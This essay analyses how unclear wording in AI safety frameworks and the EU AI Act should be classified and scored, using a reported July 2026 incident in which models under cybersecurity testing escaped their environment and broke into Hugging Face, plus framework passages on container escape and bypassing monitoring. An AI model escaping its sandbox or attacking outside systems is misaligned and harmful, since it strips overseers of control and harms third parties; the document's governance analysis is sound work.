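Most of the duties in OpenAI's framework depend on whether a model is in development, deployed internally or deployed externally. This seems to be based on the assumption that a model can do little to outsiders until the developer gives them access to it.

The assumption failed in July 2026, when models broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities.

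The term "external deployment" fits this case poorly, though one could apply it because the models acted on another company's computers. Developers normally use the term for giving outsiders access to a model. OpenAI's own example is a frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally", and OpenAI had not planned what happened here. The duties that come with external deployment would also fit badly. They include safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and checking their identities, but no malicious user was involved.

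"Internal deployment" is more plausible. OpenAI ran the models on its own infrastructure for its own purposes, and in ordinary English a company that sets many agents to work on its computers has arguably deployed them. However, the framework places evaluation before deployment. Covered models undergo automated tests "prior to deployment", and OpenAI calls the model under test a "deployment candidate", which presumably means it has not been deployed yet.

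That leaves development, which fits best and carries the lightest duties. A High model in development needs security controls, and OpenAI's list includes network segmentation and workload isolation, both relevant to a model that might break out. But OpenAI describes the controls as protection against "external and internal adversaries". Elsewhere it distinguishes malicious actors, whether internal or external, from the risk of a misaligned model, so by "internal adversaries" it probably meant people. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment during development only at the Critical level, and it was unclear whether the leading model had reached that level.

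OpenAI owed safeguards against misalignment if the July tests were large-scale internal deployment (at least on the unconditional reading of the cybersecurity row), but not if they were development of a High model. "Development" seems clearly to fit the wording better, because OpenAI consistently separates testing a model from deploying it. A court that cared more about purpose might disagree, as the judges in *Garner v Burr* counted a chicken coop as a vehicle in order to protect the road. OpenAI presumably asks for more safeguards before release because release exposes outsiders to risk, and these tests did too.

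### The testing-scope clause

OpenAI's framework can cover models that have not been deployed externally. It counts "significant agents deployed only internally" among covered deployments if they substantially advance the capability frontier. OpenAI will also choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development" for the framework to cover if its forecasts and threat models justify treating a model as a potential severe risk before external deployment.

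So the drafters had foreseen dangerous models in development and had provided a way to cover them. But the provision depends on OpenAI's own forecasts, and in July these were wrong. Constantin quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that it had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. A wrong forecast is a mistake about the facts and doesn't make "deployment" or "development" any less clear.

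Covering the model earlier might not have been enough, because the first thing OpenAI does with a covered model is test it. The framework calls for tests with the most capable settings, the best available software tools, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. These instructions are sensible for finding out what an attacker could do with the model, but they also make it more dangerous during the test. The drafters seem to have assumed that measuring a capability is safe as long as nobody has released the model. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported OpenAI's later view that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

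### Could the drafters have foreseen it?

OpenAI foresaw much of this. The framework's High cybersecurity row warns of models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring. An appendix on misaligned models gives "trying to escape a container" as an example of behaviour that would count against a model in realistic tests. It also proposes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past weaker copies of the company's real security controls. When the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised it for prominently including risks from misalignment during internal deployment.

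The drafters wrote less about who would be harmed. In the High row, the only threat they mention from a model that bypasses controls is to OpenAI's own handling of risks. In the Critical row, they mention attacks on military and industrial systems and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, but do not connect them with testing. OpenAI never describes an evaluation that harms an unrelated company. Still, anyone who runs hacking tests could have foreseen that a model that escapes its container may then attack somebody else, so the July incident is much closer to Hart's skateboard than to Waismann's gigantic cat.

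A rater should therefore record most of the problem as silence. OpenAI foresaw escapes, but it tied its safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment and left models under evaluation with less protection. A smaller part of the problem is open texture in "external deployment" and "internal adversaries", because the drafters probably had not considered a model that reached outsiders or attacked from inside without any human adversary. Pachocki said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". That is good advice but a weak defence, because the company had described much of the event in its own appendix.

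The appendix also limits in advance what OpenAI has to do about unforeseen harms. The company can meet its standard for misaligned models by showing that it has dealt with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. The word "known" is clear enough to settle cases in which a model causes harm by a route that nobody knew about. It settles them in the developer's favour, because OpenAI may still have met the standard.

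By May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI had gone a little further. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies to models deployed externally and, "in some cases", to models deployed internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI did not specify the cases. It also promised to record the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Even if an escape from testing was not foreseeable in May, it has been since July, so a developer that omits it from a new framework now does so knowingly.

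Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways in which speakers deal with a case that their words did not anticipate. They can simply decide it, let the old word take on a second sense, or coin new terms, as people did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". OpenAI has mostly divided the stages more finely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with sandboxing as the main one during research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, which makes the category matter less. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That duty would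 begin well before anything one could call deployment. (A promise to review the framework after surprises is another remedy, with its own drafting problems.)

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

European lawyers have been arguing about a similar question. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also escaped from tests, how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

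Article 2(8) is probably the most relevant provision. It excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. On its face, this exclusion covers an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. It would not cover further tests of a model already on the market.

The article also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines this, roughly, as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the legal requirements. OpenAI set up its tests in an isolated environment, but the models ended up on Hugging Face's live servers. If the exception depends on what the developer planned, these were laboratory tests and the exemption applies. If it depends on where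 the models operated, part of the testing took place in the real world. The definition supports the first reading, since nobody sent the models to Hugging Face to gather data or check compliance. The drafters apparently assumed that whoever runs a test decides where it happens.

The Commission could also argue that the exemption protects the activity of testing and that breaking into another company is not part of that activity. This argument is attractive, but it may apply too widely. Almost any laboratory accident goes beyond the experiment that caused it, and an exemption that lapsed whenever something went wrong would give researchers little certainty.

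A broad reading would give OpenAI more duties under its own framework if "deployment" includes evaluations, but fewer under the AI Act if "testing" includes whatever a model does after it escapes. OpenAI chooses how to read its own framework, whereas the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models and the EU's courts can review its decisions. Schauer, in *Friedrich Waismann and the Distinctive Logic of Legal Language*, stresses that a legal system has to reach a decision even when language does not supply one. The Commission may have to do so soon. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

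## Classifying a whole clause and checking that raters agree

Lawyers arguing about the AI Act's research exemption can concentrate on a few words. Someone scoring a safety framework has to work through dozens of clauses, and one clause often contains several kinds of latitude. Testing for each kind in a fixed order makes them harder to confuse. It also lets a second rater repeat the work and find the step where the two raters disagree.

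### The order of the tests

1. Mark the trigger and the duty, and copy in any definitions and cross-references they rely on.
2. Look for rival readings of each phrase. Write them out with a case in which they give different results, and drop any reading that the rest of the document rules out.
3. Look for breadth, meaning clearly different things that a phrase covers, where the difference matters to what you want to find out.
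4. Look for borderline cases, assuming that you know all the facts.
5. Look for plausible cases that the drafters did not foresee and that their words leave unsettled.

Classification starts with the trigger and duty because a broad word's effect depends on where it appears in the clause, so a label alone is little help in judging how much the developer has promised.

The rater should look for rival readings next, because nobody can judge borderline cases until the meaning is fixed. Suppose a company promises to delay a release "if our testers find the model deceptive", and one tester out of 40 does. The company must delay if the phrase means any of the testers, but need not if it means the testers as a group. The case is clear on each reading, but a rater who has not separated them will feel some doubt and will probably attribute it to vagueness. If neither reading can be ruled out, the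 rater should do the remaining steps once for each.

In step 3, the rater lists what a term clearly covers, which gives them something to compare doubtful cases with in step 4. The list also lets them rule out many broad words before they look for vagueness. The order of these two steps matters less than the order of the others. Unforeseen cases come last because the rater must work out what the drafters settled before identifying what they left unsettled.

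Raters sometimes need to return to an earlier step. If two raters reach step 4 and are confident of opposite answers, they may have different readings of the clause in mind and should try step 2 again.

Raters should give a phrase every label that applies. In the earlier example, "restrict" was both general and, in borderline cases, vague. A rater who had to choose one label would record only one of these features. Two raters who noticed both but chose different labels would also appear to disagree when they did not.

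### One row, phrase by phrase

The High threshold for biological and chemical capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good exercise because it covers so much in one sentence. In May 2026, OpenAI reused that sentence almost unchanged in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The row requires security controls and misuse safeguards for models that can help novices create known threats. A careful rater might label its phrases as follows (the success rates are invented):

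| Phrase | Part | Labels | Case that supports the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "assistance" | Trigger | General | Written instructions and live advice on a failed experiment both count |
| "meaningful" | Trigger | Vague | 14 novices in 100 succeed with the model, and 10 in 100 with tools from 2021 |
| "tools available in 2021" | Trigger | None that matters | A rival's model from 2025 is clearly not in the baseline |
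| "basic relevant technical background" | Trigger | General, vague | A pharmacy student and a laboratory technician both have one; someone who last studied chemistry at school 20 years ago might not |
| "enables them" | Trigger | Ambiguous, vague | One novice in 10,000 succeeds |
| "known biological or chemical threats" | Trigger | General | A toxic gas and an infectious disease both count |
| "security controls" | Duty | General | Two companies apply the same security principle with very different equipment |
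| "safeguards against misuse" | Duty | General, vague | Refusal training and identity checks both count; it is unclear how much of either is enough |
| "external deployment" | Duty | Open texture | A model reaches outsiders by escaping from a test |

The hardest phrase to classify is "enables them", where "them" refers to the novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the phrase for leaving unclear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. "The gap in the fence enables burglars to get in" is true if a single burglar could fit through the gap, but "the course enables students to pass the exam" is false if only one student in 10,000 passes. One rater could conclude that "enables" plus a plural has two readings here, and label the phrase ambiguous. Another could say that it has one meaning, which leaves open how many novices are enough, and label it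 vague. The linguists' tests can't settle which label is right, because a model that enables most novices also enables some.

The table gives both labels because the burglar reading seems to be available and because, on the student reading, a success rate of 30% would be borderline. A rate of 0.01% is not borderline on either reading, so it does not show that the clause is vague. OpenAI's description of the risk lends some support to the burglar reading. OpenAI is concerned that terror attacks will become more likely and more frequent, and even a low success rate could have that effect if enough people tried.

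"Novice" is easier to classify than it looks, because OpenAI defines it. The word appears in quotation marks and means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In ordinary English, the clearest example of a novice is someone with no training, who does not meet this definition. Fortune (2025) described "novice uplift" more loosely, as help for people with limited scientific knowledge, which could include people OpenAI's definition leaves out. A defined term has the meaning its definition gives it, so "novice" is not ambiguous here, though a rater who started from the news coverage might call it that. The definition also makes the threshold easier to reach, since a model needs to provide less help to someone who already knows the basics.

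The definition allows one rival reading, in which "anyone with" a basic technical background includes a professor of virology. Raters can drop this reading at Step 2, because OpenAI reserves experts for the Critical row and a professor of virology is not a novice.

Two raters could also treat "meaningful" differently. One might look for the improvement in success rates at which help becomes meaningful. The other might regard the word as evaluative, because people who agree on the improvement can disagree about how much risk it adds. Both would label it vague, but for different reasons, which they should write down. The Frontier Governance Framework offers examples, such as detailed information similar to what a person would get from talking to an expert. These are of limited help because they describe the quality of the information, whereas the trigger depends on what the novice can do with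 it, so a model could meet the examples even if every novice in a trial failed.

Neither framework has a firm rule for a borderline improvement. In the newer one, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule this out. This describes past practice but does not commit OpenAI to doing the same next time. OpenAI also says that its finding on a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company therefore keeps the discretion to decide what "meaningful" requires.

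The 2021 baseline is the most precise part of the trigger. Only the tools of 2021 count in the comparison, so a model can cross the threshold even if rivals have released equally helpful ones. Rivals' models can still affect OpenAI's duty, however. A later section on marginal risk lets OpenAI require less of itself when another developer has already released a system that is dangerous enough, provided that OpenAI stays more protective than that developer and shares information to support the claim. A rater who read only the trigger would miss this provision. None of the four labels fits it, because it is an explicit permission.

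Raters can also disagree because some follow cross-references and others don't, so they apply the same tests to different amounts of text. A rater who reads only the row may treat "High standard" as a precise term, since OpenAI capitalises it and points to an appendix. A rater who follows the reference finds that safeguards against misuse must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is vague. For security controls, the same reference leads mostly to principles such as "Zero Trust" (roughly, checking every request for access even if it comes from inside the network). Such principles leave the company a wide choice of equipment and procedures.

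The phrase "biological or chemical" can mislead a rater in a similar way. The "or" is clear, so a model that helped only with chemical threats would meet the trigger. But OpenAI says in a footnote that it will prioritize biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category, so it could fail to notice a model that met the trigger on chemistry alone. A rater should record this measurement gap separately from any fault in the wording.

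Step 5 can question the assumption that the person who gets help also does the laboratory work. Suppose a novice gives an AI agent a goal and the agent orders everything from outside laboratories. One rater could say that the model has not enabled the novice to create anything, since the novice never entered a laboratory. Another could reply that the words clearly apply, since people say "we built a house" when they hired builders. The second rater has the better case. The Critical row also covers models that complete the whole process through tools and equipment without human intervention, so the drafters had considered models that replace human work. "External deployment" keeps its label because the rest of the framework did not resolve the doubt about escaped models.

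### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably calling every broad word vague. "Assistance" covers many kinds of help, but a reader who knows what a model did for a novice will rarely doubt that it counts as assistance or that it doesn't. A critic might want OpenAI to list the kinds of help it tests for, but calling the word vague suggests that OpenAI should define more precisely what counts as assistance.

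A second mistake is to call a text ambiguous because people disagree about it. The legal lexicographer Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, warns that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity. He also observes that American judges carefully define ambiguity as openness to more than one reasonable interpretation, but seldom find it in the text before them. In safety frameworks, the disagreement is often about policy. Readers who agree on what "2021" means will still disagree about using it as a baseline. Some will think it is too strict now that so many capable models are available, and others will think it is the only honest comparison.

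Raters can also invent readings that nobody would act on. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, asked graduate students to look for ambiguities in American rules for electronic health records. One rule requires software to end a session after "a predetermined time of inactivity". A student pointed out that "time" can mean a time of day, so the rule might require the software to log everyone off after closing time. The words "of inactivity" make that reading very hard to sustain.

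Massey and colleagues took a more generous view. They listed this among the subtle ambiguities they had missed, and argued that a statement is ambiguous if readers find it so, because no authority exists to correct them. That may be reasonable for software engineers, who can ask a lawyer about anything that puzzles them, but it goes too far for scoring, because an inventive enough reader could make any clause fail. Other software requirements researchers, cited by Massey and colleagues, call an ambiguity "innocuous" when only one interpretation would be reasonable. A rater can apply the same idea by keeping a second reading only if someone could defend it from the text. OpenAI's conditional reading of its cybersecurity row passes that test, even though the other reading is better.

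An unclear duty is also easy to confuse with an impossible one. Two of the students considered a rule on access control unambiguous but thought engineers could not build software to comply with it. The rule says the software must "permit only authorized users" to reach health information, and no system keeps out every intruder. Similarly, a developer's promise to prevent all misuse of a model would be clear but impossible to keep. A critic should object that the promise isn't credible, rather than that it is unclear.

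### Asking about other readers

Raters who dislike a company, or work for one, may find ambiguities where it suits them. *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, studies how such preferences affect the way people read statutes. Its abstract, as quoted by the law blog Litigation and Trial (2010), distinguishes two meanings of "ambiguous". Someone who calls a text ambiguous may mean that they are uncertain what it means, or that readers as a group would disagree about it, "however certain each of them may be individually".

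Farnsworth and his co-authors asked nearly 1,000 law students whether they found a statute ambiguous and whether other readers would agree about its meaning. The policy a student preferred strongly biased answers to the first question, but answers to the second did not show this bias.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and Nathan Calvin each answered the first question as one would expect. If they had been required to predict whether uninvolved readers would agree, OpenAI would have found it harder to rely on its drafters' intentions, and Calvin would have had to address the doubts that AI Lab Watch published in April 2025.

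Results from law students reading statutes may not apply to professional raters reading safety frameworks, and raters can be wrong about how other readers will interpret a phrase. Still, the change is easy to make. Before raters choose any label, they can answer a question on the scoring form: "Would competent readers with no stake in the answer disagree about what this phrase requires?"

Garner's warning implies a limit to this question, though. Readers may disagree because a phrase has two meanings, because the case is borderline, or because nobody foresaw it. They will also agree about a general term such as "assistance", even though it leaves plenty of latitude. The question is therefore a useful check on bias at the steps that deal with doubt about meaning, but it can't identify the kind of latitude and won't detect most generality.

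### Agreement corrected for chance

If two raters label the same phrases independently, we can measure how often they agree. The percentage alone is misleading, because raters who guessed would agree some of the time too. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

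The figures in the following examples are invented. Two raters read 100 clauses and decide whether each clause leaves the developer any latitude. They agree on 90, and each rater marks 80 as leaving some. If they assigned those marks at random, both would say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

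Next, the raters take 100 clauses that do leave latitude and decide which of the four kinds is the main one in each. Each rater uses each label 25 times, and they agree on 55 clauses. Chance agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, so kappa is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. On a scale that many researchers use, the first result counts as "substantial" agreement and the second as only "fair". These raters can reliably say that a clause leaves latitude but often disagree about which kind, so a reader should put more trust in the first judgement.

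Kappa can also be low because nearly all the clauses fall into one category, even when the raters mostly agree. Suppose the raters again agree on 90 of 100 clauses about whether there is any latitude, but each marks 95 as having some. Chance agreement rises to 0.905, slightly above their actual agreement of 0.90, so kappa falls to about −0.05. The raters never agreed that a clause had no latitude, so there is no evidence that they can recognise one. Frameworks are full of loose clauses, so this could easily happen. It is best to report the raw percentage alongside kappa and to include some tightly worded clauses in the sample.

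The basic version of kappa assumes that each item gets exactly one label. If phrases can have several labels, the simplest solution is to compute kappa separately for each kind, treating "vague or not" and "ambiguous or not" as different questions. Agreement may well differ between kinds. Raters who agree about which terms are vague could still often disagree about which have open texture, and a single average would hide that difference.

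### How well people have done

The health-records study is one of the few to ask people to sort unclear wording by type. Massey and colleagues analysed answers from 17 students in a graduate course on privacy. Nine called themselves technologists, and the researchers grouped the other eight as policy analysts. After a tutorial in the previous class, the students had 50 minutes to record every ambiguity they found in 23 paragraphs of regulation.

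The researchers gave them six types. Three (lexical, syntactic and referential) correspond to ambiguity in the strict sense, and the fourth was vagueness. The fifth, "incompleteness", meant too little detail, as in a rule that gives "certain users" a power without specifying which users. This type is close to generality. The sixth, "semantic" ambiguity, covered sentences that need more context. For example, "Fred and Ethel are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people. None of the six types corresponded to open texture.

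The students found about 33 ambiguities each on average, and most often recorded vagueness. Their agreement on whether a paragraph was unambiguous was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.0446. All 17 students thought one paragraph was ambiguous and 16 thought another was, but they showed little agreement about the remaining 21.

The researchers measured agreement on the number of ambiguities of each type with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in counts that comes from differences in the text rather than differences between raters. It was 0.316, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They called this fair, and encouraging given the limited training and time.

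The real agreement may have been lower, because the measure compares only counts. If one student found a vague term at the start of a paragraph and another found a different one at the end, they counted as agreeing. On the other hand, poor conditions may have reduced agreement. One participant marked 55 ambiguities in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the last twelve, apparently because of exhaustion. Raters of safety frameworks can avoid both problems by dividing the text into phrases beforehand and working in short sessions.

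The raters' backgrounds also mattered. The policy analysts found on average 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, who found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness. Massey and colleagues suggest that professional training may explain this, since lawyers and linguists look for second meanings while engineers look for missing specifications. A panel drawn from one profession might therefore reach a good kappa because its members overlook the same things.

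The students were even worse at guessing whether an ambiguity was deliberate. The correlation fell to 0.201 for intentional ambiguities by type. They did better where the purpose was fairly obvious. For example, 13 of them thought that the regulators had deliberately left "emergency" undefined in a rule on emergency access. It would be better for raters of frameworks to leave the drafters' motives out of the labels, since raters can seldom check those motives.

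In a follow-up study, *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015), 48 participants identified 373 ambiguities and explained their choices. They could consistently pick out words and phrases they considered ambiguous, but they could not agree on a rationale for classifying them. The researchers concluded that engineers should find the doubtful passages and leave it to specialists to resolve them.

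The same division of labour could work for safety frameworks, with several people marking phrases and a smaller group, trained on the tests, classifying them. Every label should come with the case that supports it, as in the last column of the table above. If one rater writes "ambiguous: one novice in 10,000" and another writes "vague: 30% of novices", a third person can see that both have a point, instead of having to guess from the labels alone. It is uncertain whether tests of this sort would produce much higher agreement than the students managed, because nobody appears to have published figures from trying them on safety frameworks.

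### Language models as raters

A language model can label every phrase in a framework in minutes and do it again with different instructions, which makes it an attractive second rater. Recent work on how models apply written rules gives some idea of what to expect. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) notes that developers increasingly govern AI systems with principles in ordinary language, which readers can interpret differently. It tests two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One is to rewrite the rules that caused disagreement, much as an agency revises a regulation. The other is to keep the rules and tell the interpreters how to read them, as courts do with their conventions for interpreting statutes. Each remedy made judgements significantly more consistent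 across a panel of interpreters.

The second remedy should make raters cautious about a high kappa. If a scoring manual defines "enables novices" as "enables at least one novice", agreement will rise among both human and model raters, but OpenAI's sentence will be as unclear as before, and OpenAI will still be free to read it the other way. Anyone who publishes scores should therefore publish the manual too, and should still record the text as ambiguous wherever the manual resolved an ambiguity.

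Models can also agree with one another and still disagree with people. Purushothama and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, asked models to interpret legal language and found that changing the format of the question could greatly change their conclusions. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgements. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so those results may no longer hold, but checking takes little work. A rater can put each question to the model in several forms, discard labels that change with the format, and compute kappa between the model and human raters on a sample of clauses. Comparing two copies of one model is a poor substitute, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

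## Scoring the four kinds separately, and how a single score misleads

Raters can label every phrase in a framework correctly and still mislead people when they turn the labels into a grade, which is all most readers see. Three published assessments of AI companies' promises each group several kinds of unclear wording under one heading.

### What existing rubrics ask

Stelling and colleagues gave each company a mark from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. A capability threshold had to be "precise enough to provide a clear signal on the level of risk", which is mainly a test for vagueness. Companies lost marks for phrases such as "meaningful uplift" if they didn't specify what counts as meaningful. For safeguards, Stelling and colleagues asked whether the company had precisely defined its measures, which is mainly a test for generality. They also gave lower marks for discretionary language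 such as "we may consider", although this is usually a clear and explicit permission. They combined all these marks into one percentage.

The evaluators say "vague commitments" make it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned responses are adequate, and tell whether it has kept its promises. A general duty causes only the first two problems. If a company promises to restrict access and then caps each customer's requests, an outsider could not have predicted the cap and may think it inadequate, but can easily see that the company kept its promise.

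The second assessment covers eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as "does the company take steps to protect children?", and answers them from what each company had published by the end of 2024.

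They complain that the wording of the commitments is "often vague, leading to significant ambiguity". They list the question about children as an example of vagueness, but also call it "exceptionally broad". They say a company could stop its models from generating abuse material or monitor how young children use its chatbot, and that these protect children "in very different senses". But if one company did the first and another did the second, it would be natural to say that both protected children. The phrase has one broad meaning, so the main problem is generality.

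Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This seems a fair way to decide whether a company kept a general promise, since any real step fulfils one. But readers can't tell from the point how little the promise required.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) give a C to a safety framework that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail", and a D to one with "vague risk identification and mitigations". A threshold can be unclear because it has borderline cases or two readings, and "vague" mitigations may only be general. The index sets no fixed weights within a subject, so one reviewer could give a C because nobody can tell where a threshold lies, and another because nobody can tell who applies it, and the institute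 then averages the grades.

### Forty years of "ambiguity" in American courts

American courts had a similar problem with a legal rule that depended on the word "ambiguous". In *Chevron v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court had to decide what counted as a "stationary source" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install a dirty boiler if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group objected, but the Court ruled for the agency and set out a two-step test. Judges first had to ask whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was "silent or ambiguous" on it, they had to accept the agency's answer as long as it was reasonable.

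The Chevron test treated silence and ambiguity alike from the beginning. Slocum (2018), in *Replacing the Flawed Chevron Standard*, argued that courts also used "ambiguity" to cover vagueness and generality, though linguists distinguish all three. He thought that courts also confused noticing that a text has several possible meanings with choosing the best one. He argued that this made the test unpredictable and poor at dividing power between courts and agencies.

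The kinds matter here because resolving them takes different skills. When a sentence has two readings, judges are good at weighing grammar and context as evidence of which one Congress meant. But grammar can't determine the number when Congress has told an agency to set "appropriate" limits on a pollutant, so someone has to choose it as a matter of policy. Slocum proposed that courts should presume that some categories of question are theirs to decide and leave others to agencies.

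Slocum thought this would better explain cases such as *King v Burwell* (2015). A health insurance law offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State", and the Court had to decide whether federally run exchanges counted. It refused to defer to the tax authorities and interpreted the phrase itself, citing the question's economic and political importance. Under Slocum's approach, a court could presumably have decided the question itself simply because it was about how to read a phrase.

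Doerfler's *The "Ambiguity" Fallacy* examines a popular argument that *Chevron* was unlawful and concludes that the argument appears to depend on an ambiguity in the term "ambiguity".

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*. Herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their independent judgement about what a statute means, and that they may not defer to an agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. Chief Justice Roberts added that nobody had found a useful definition of ambiguity, so one judge might see it everywhere and another might never see it.

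The Court did not adopt Slocum's categories, and it relied mainly on the 1946 Act rather than linguistics. But it did distinguish ambiguity from delegation. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that leave an agency some flexibility. When a statute uses such words, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

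A framework score gives nobody legal power, so less depends on it. Still, someone told only that a commitment is "unclear" can't tell whether a more careful reading would settle the matter or somebody has to make a choice the text leaves open.

### Two frameworks with the same score

In this invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each publish a framework with ten commitments. A rater flags four commitments in each framework, for one phrase each, and reports that both frameworks are 60% clear.

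Three of the flagged phrases appear in both companies' commitments. Both companies promise to "restrict access" to dangerous models and to "publish a summary" of their test results, which are general duties. Both apply their rules to "a model", which has open texture.

The fourth phrase is a trigger for calling in an outside auditor. Alder will call one in if a model solves "a large share" of 50 hacking problems, and Birch will if a model crosses "our biology threshold and our hacking threshold or our autonomy threshold".

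Suppose each company tests 100 models over the next few years. At Alder, 20 models clearly solve a large share of the problems, 70 clearly do not, and 10 are borderline.

At Birch, 15 models cross the biology threshold and at least one of the others, so they need an audit on either reading of the sentence. Another 40 cross the autonomy threshold but not the biology threshold, so they need an audit only if autonomy alone is enough. The remaining 45 need no audit on either reading. Birch must do 55 audits on one reading and 15 on the other, while Alder must do between 20 and 30. By choosing the interpretation that requires the fewest audits, Alder can avoid 10 and Birch can avoid 40.

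The affected models also differ in how dangerous they may be. Alder's 10 doubtful models are all near the line, so misjudging one is a small mistake. Birch's 40 could include models far above the autonomy threshold.

Birch's problem is easier to fix, however. Once someone with authority picks a reading, all 40 cases are settled. If Alder decides that 22 problems out of 50 is a large share, it still has to decide whether 21 and 20 are too.

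The promise to "restrict access" leaves no case undecided. Suppose Alder has five possible responses, ranging from shutting out every customer to capping each one at a hundred requests a day, and all five clearly keep the promise. The mildest permitted response is more useful to know than the number of responses, because a company in a hurry can choose the mildest every time.

The term "a model" causes no trouble in any of the 100 cases, because both companies test and sell one model at a time. If they start selling teams of models the year after, the term could become unclear for every product, and a rater who extrapolated from the 100 cases would have predicted no unclear cases.

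The rater could improve the score by reporting how often each audit trigger gives a single answer, which is 90% of cases for Alder and 60% for Birch. This is a sensible way to break the tie. But "restrict access" and "a model" would each get 100% by the same measure, although the company can satisfy the first by doing very little and the second may no longer give a single answer next year. There is no obvious way to convert an undecided case into a number of permitted responses, so any formula that combines them depends on weights the rater made up.

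Real scores can hide similar differences. Stelling and colleagues gave four companies 50% for their policies on stopping development, the highest mark anyone received. OpenAI commits to a halt. Meta clearly commits to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from the duty. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which leaves it free not to. Anthropic, in the version they scored, committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. The evaluators explain these differences, but a reader who compares only the marks will think the four promises are about equally good.

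### Precise wording that weakens a commitment

A company can raise its score for clarity by promising less. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to state more explicitly that the misalignment safeguards apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. Writing that condition into the table would remove an ambiguity, so a rater who counts unclear phrases would give the company a better score. But the old text better supports the reading without that condition, and the revised duty would cover fewer models than it does on that reading.

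The old ambiguity could also have raised OpenAI's grade. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of OpenAI's required safeguards that lists "safeguards against misalignment" at the High level without any condition about autonomy. The institute collected evidence until June 2026, four months after OpenAI had rejected the unconditional reading. A reviewer who relied on that entry would have given OpenAI credit for a duty the company said it did not have.

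Stelling and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they note that a company could score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch dangerous capabilities.

A score can also fall when a commitment becomes less precise but not clearly weaker. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that were "substantially accelerating" AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", and the evaluators lowered the company's score. The new wording could be weaker or stronger, depending on who applies it. A cautious reviewer could now more easily count a model that speeds up research by 60% as meeting the threshold, while a manager keen to release the model could more easily decide that even doubling the rate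 was not substantial.

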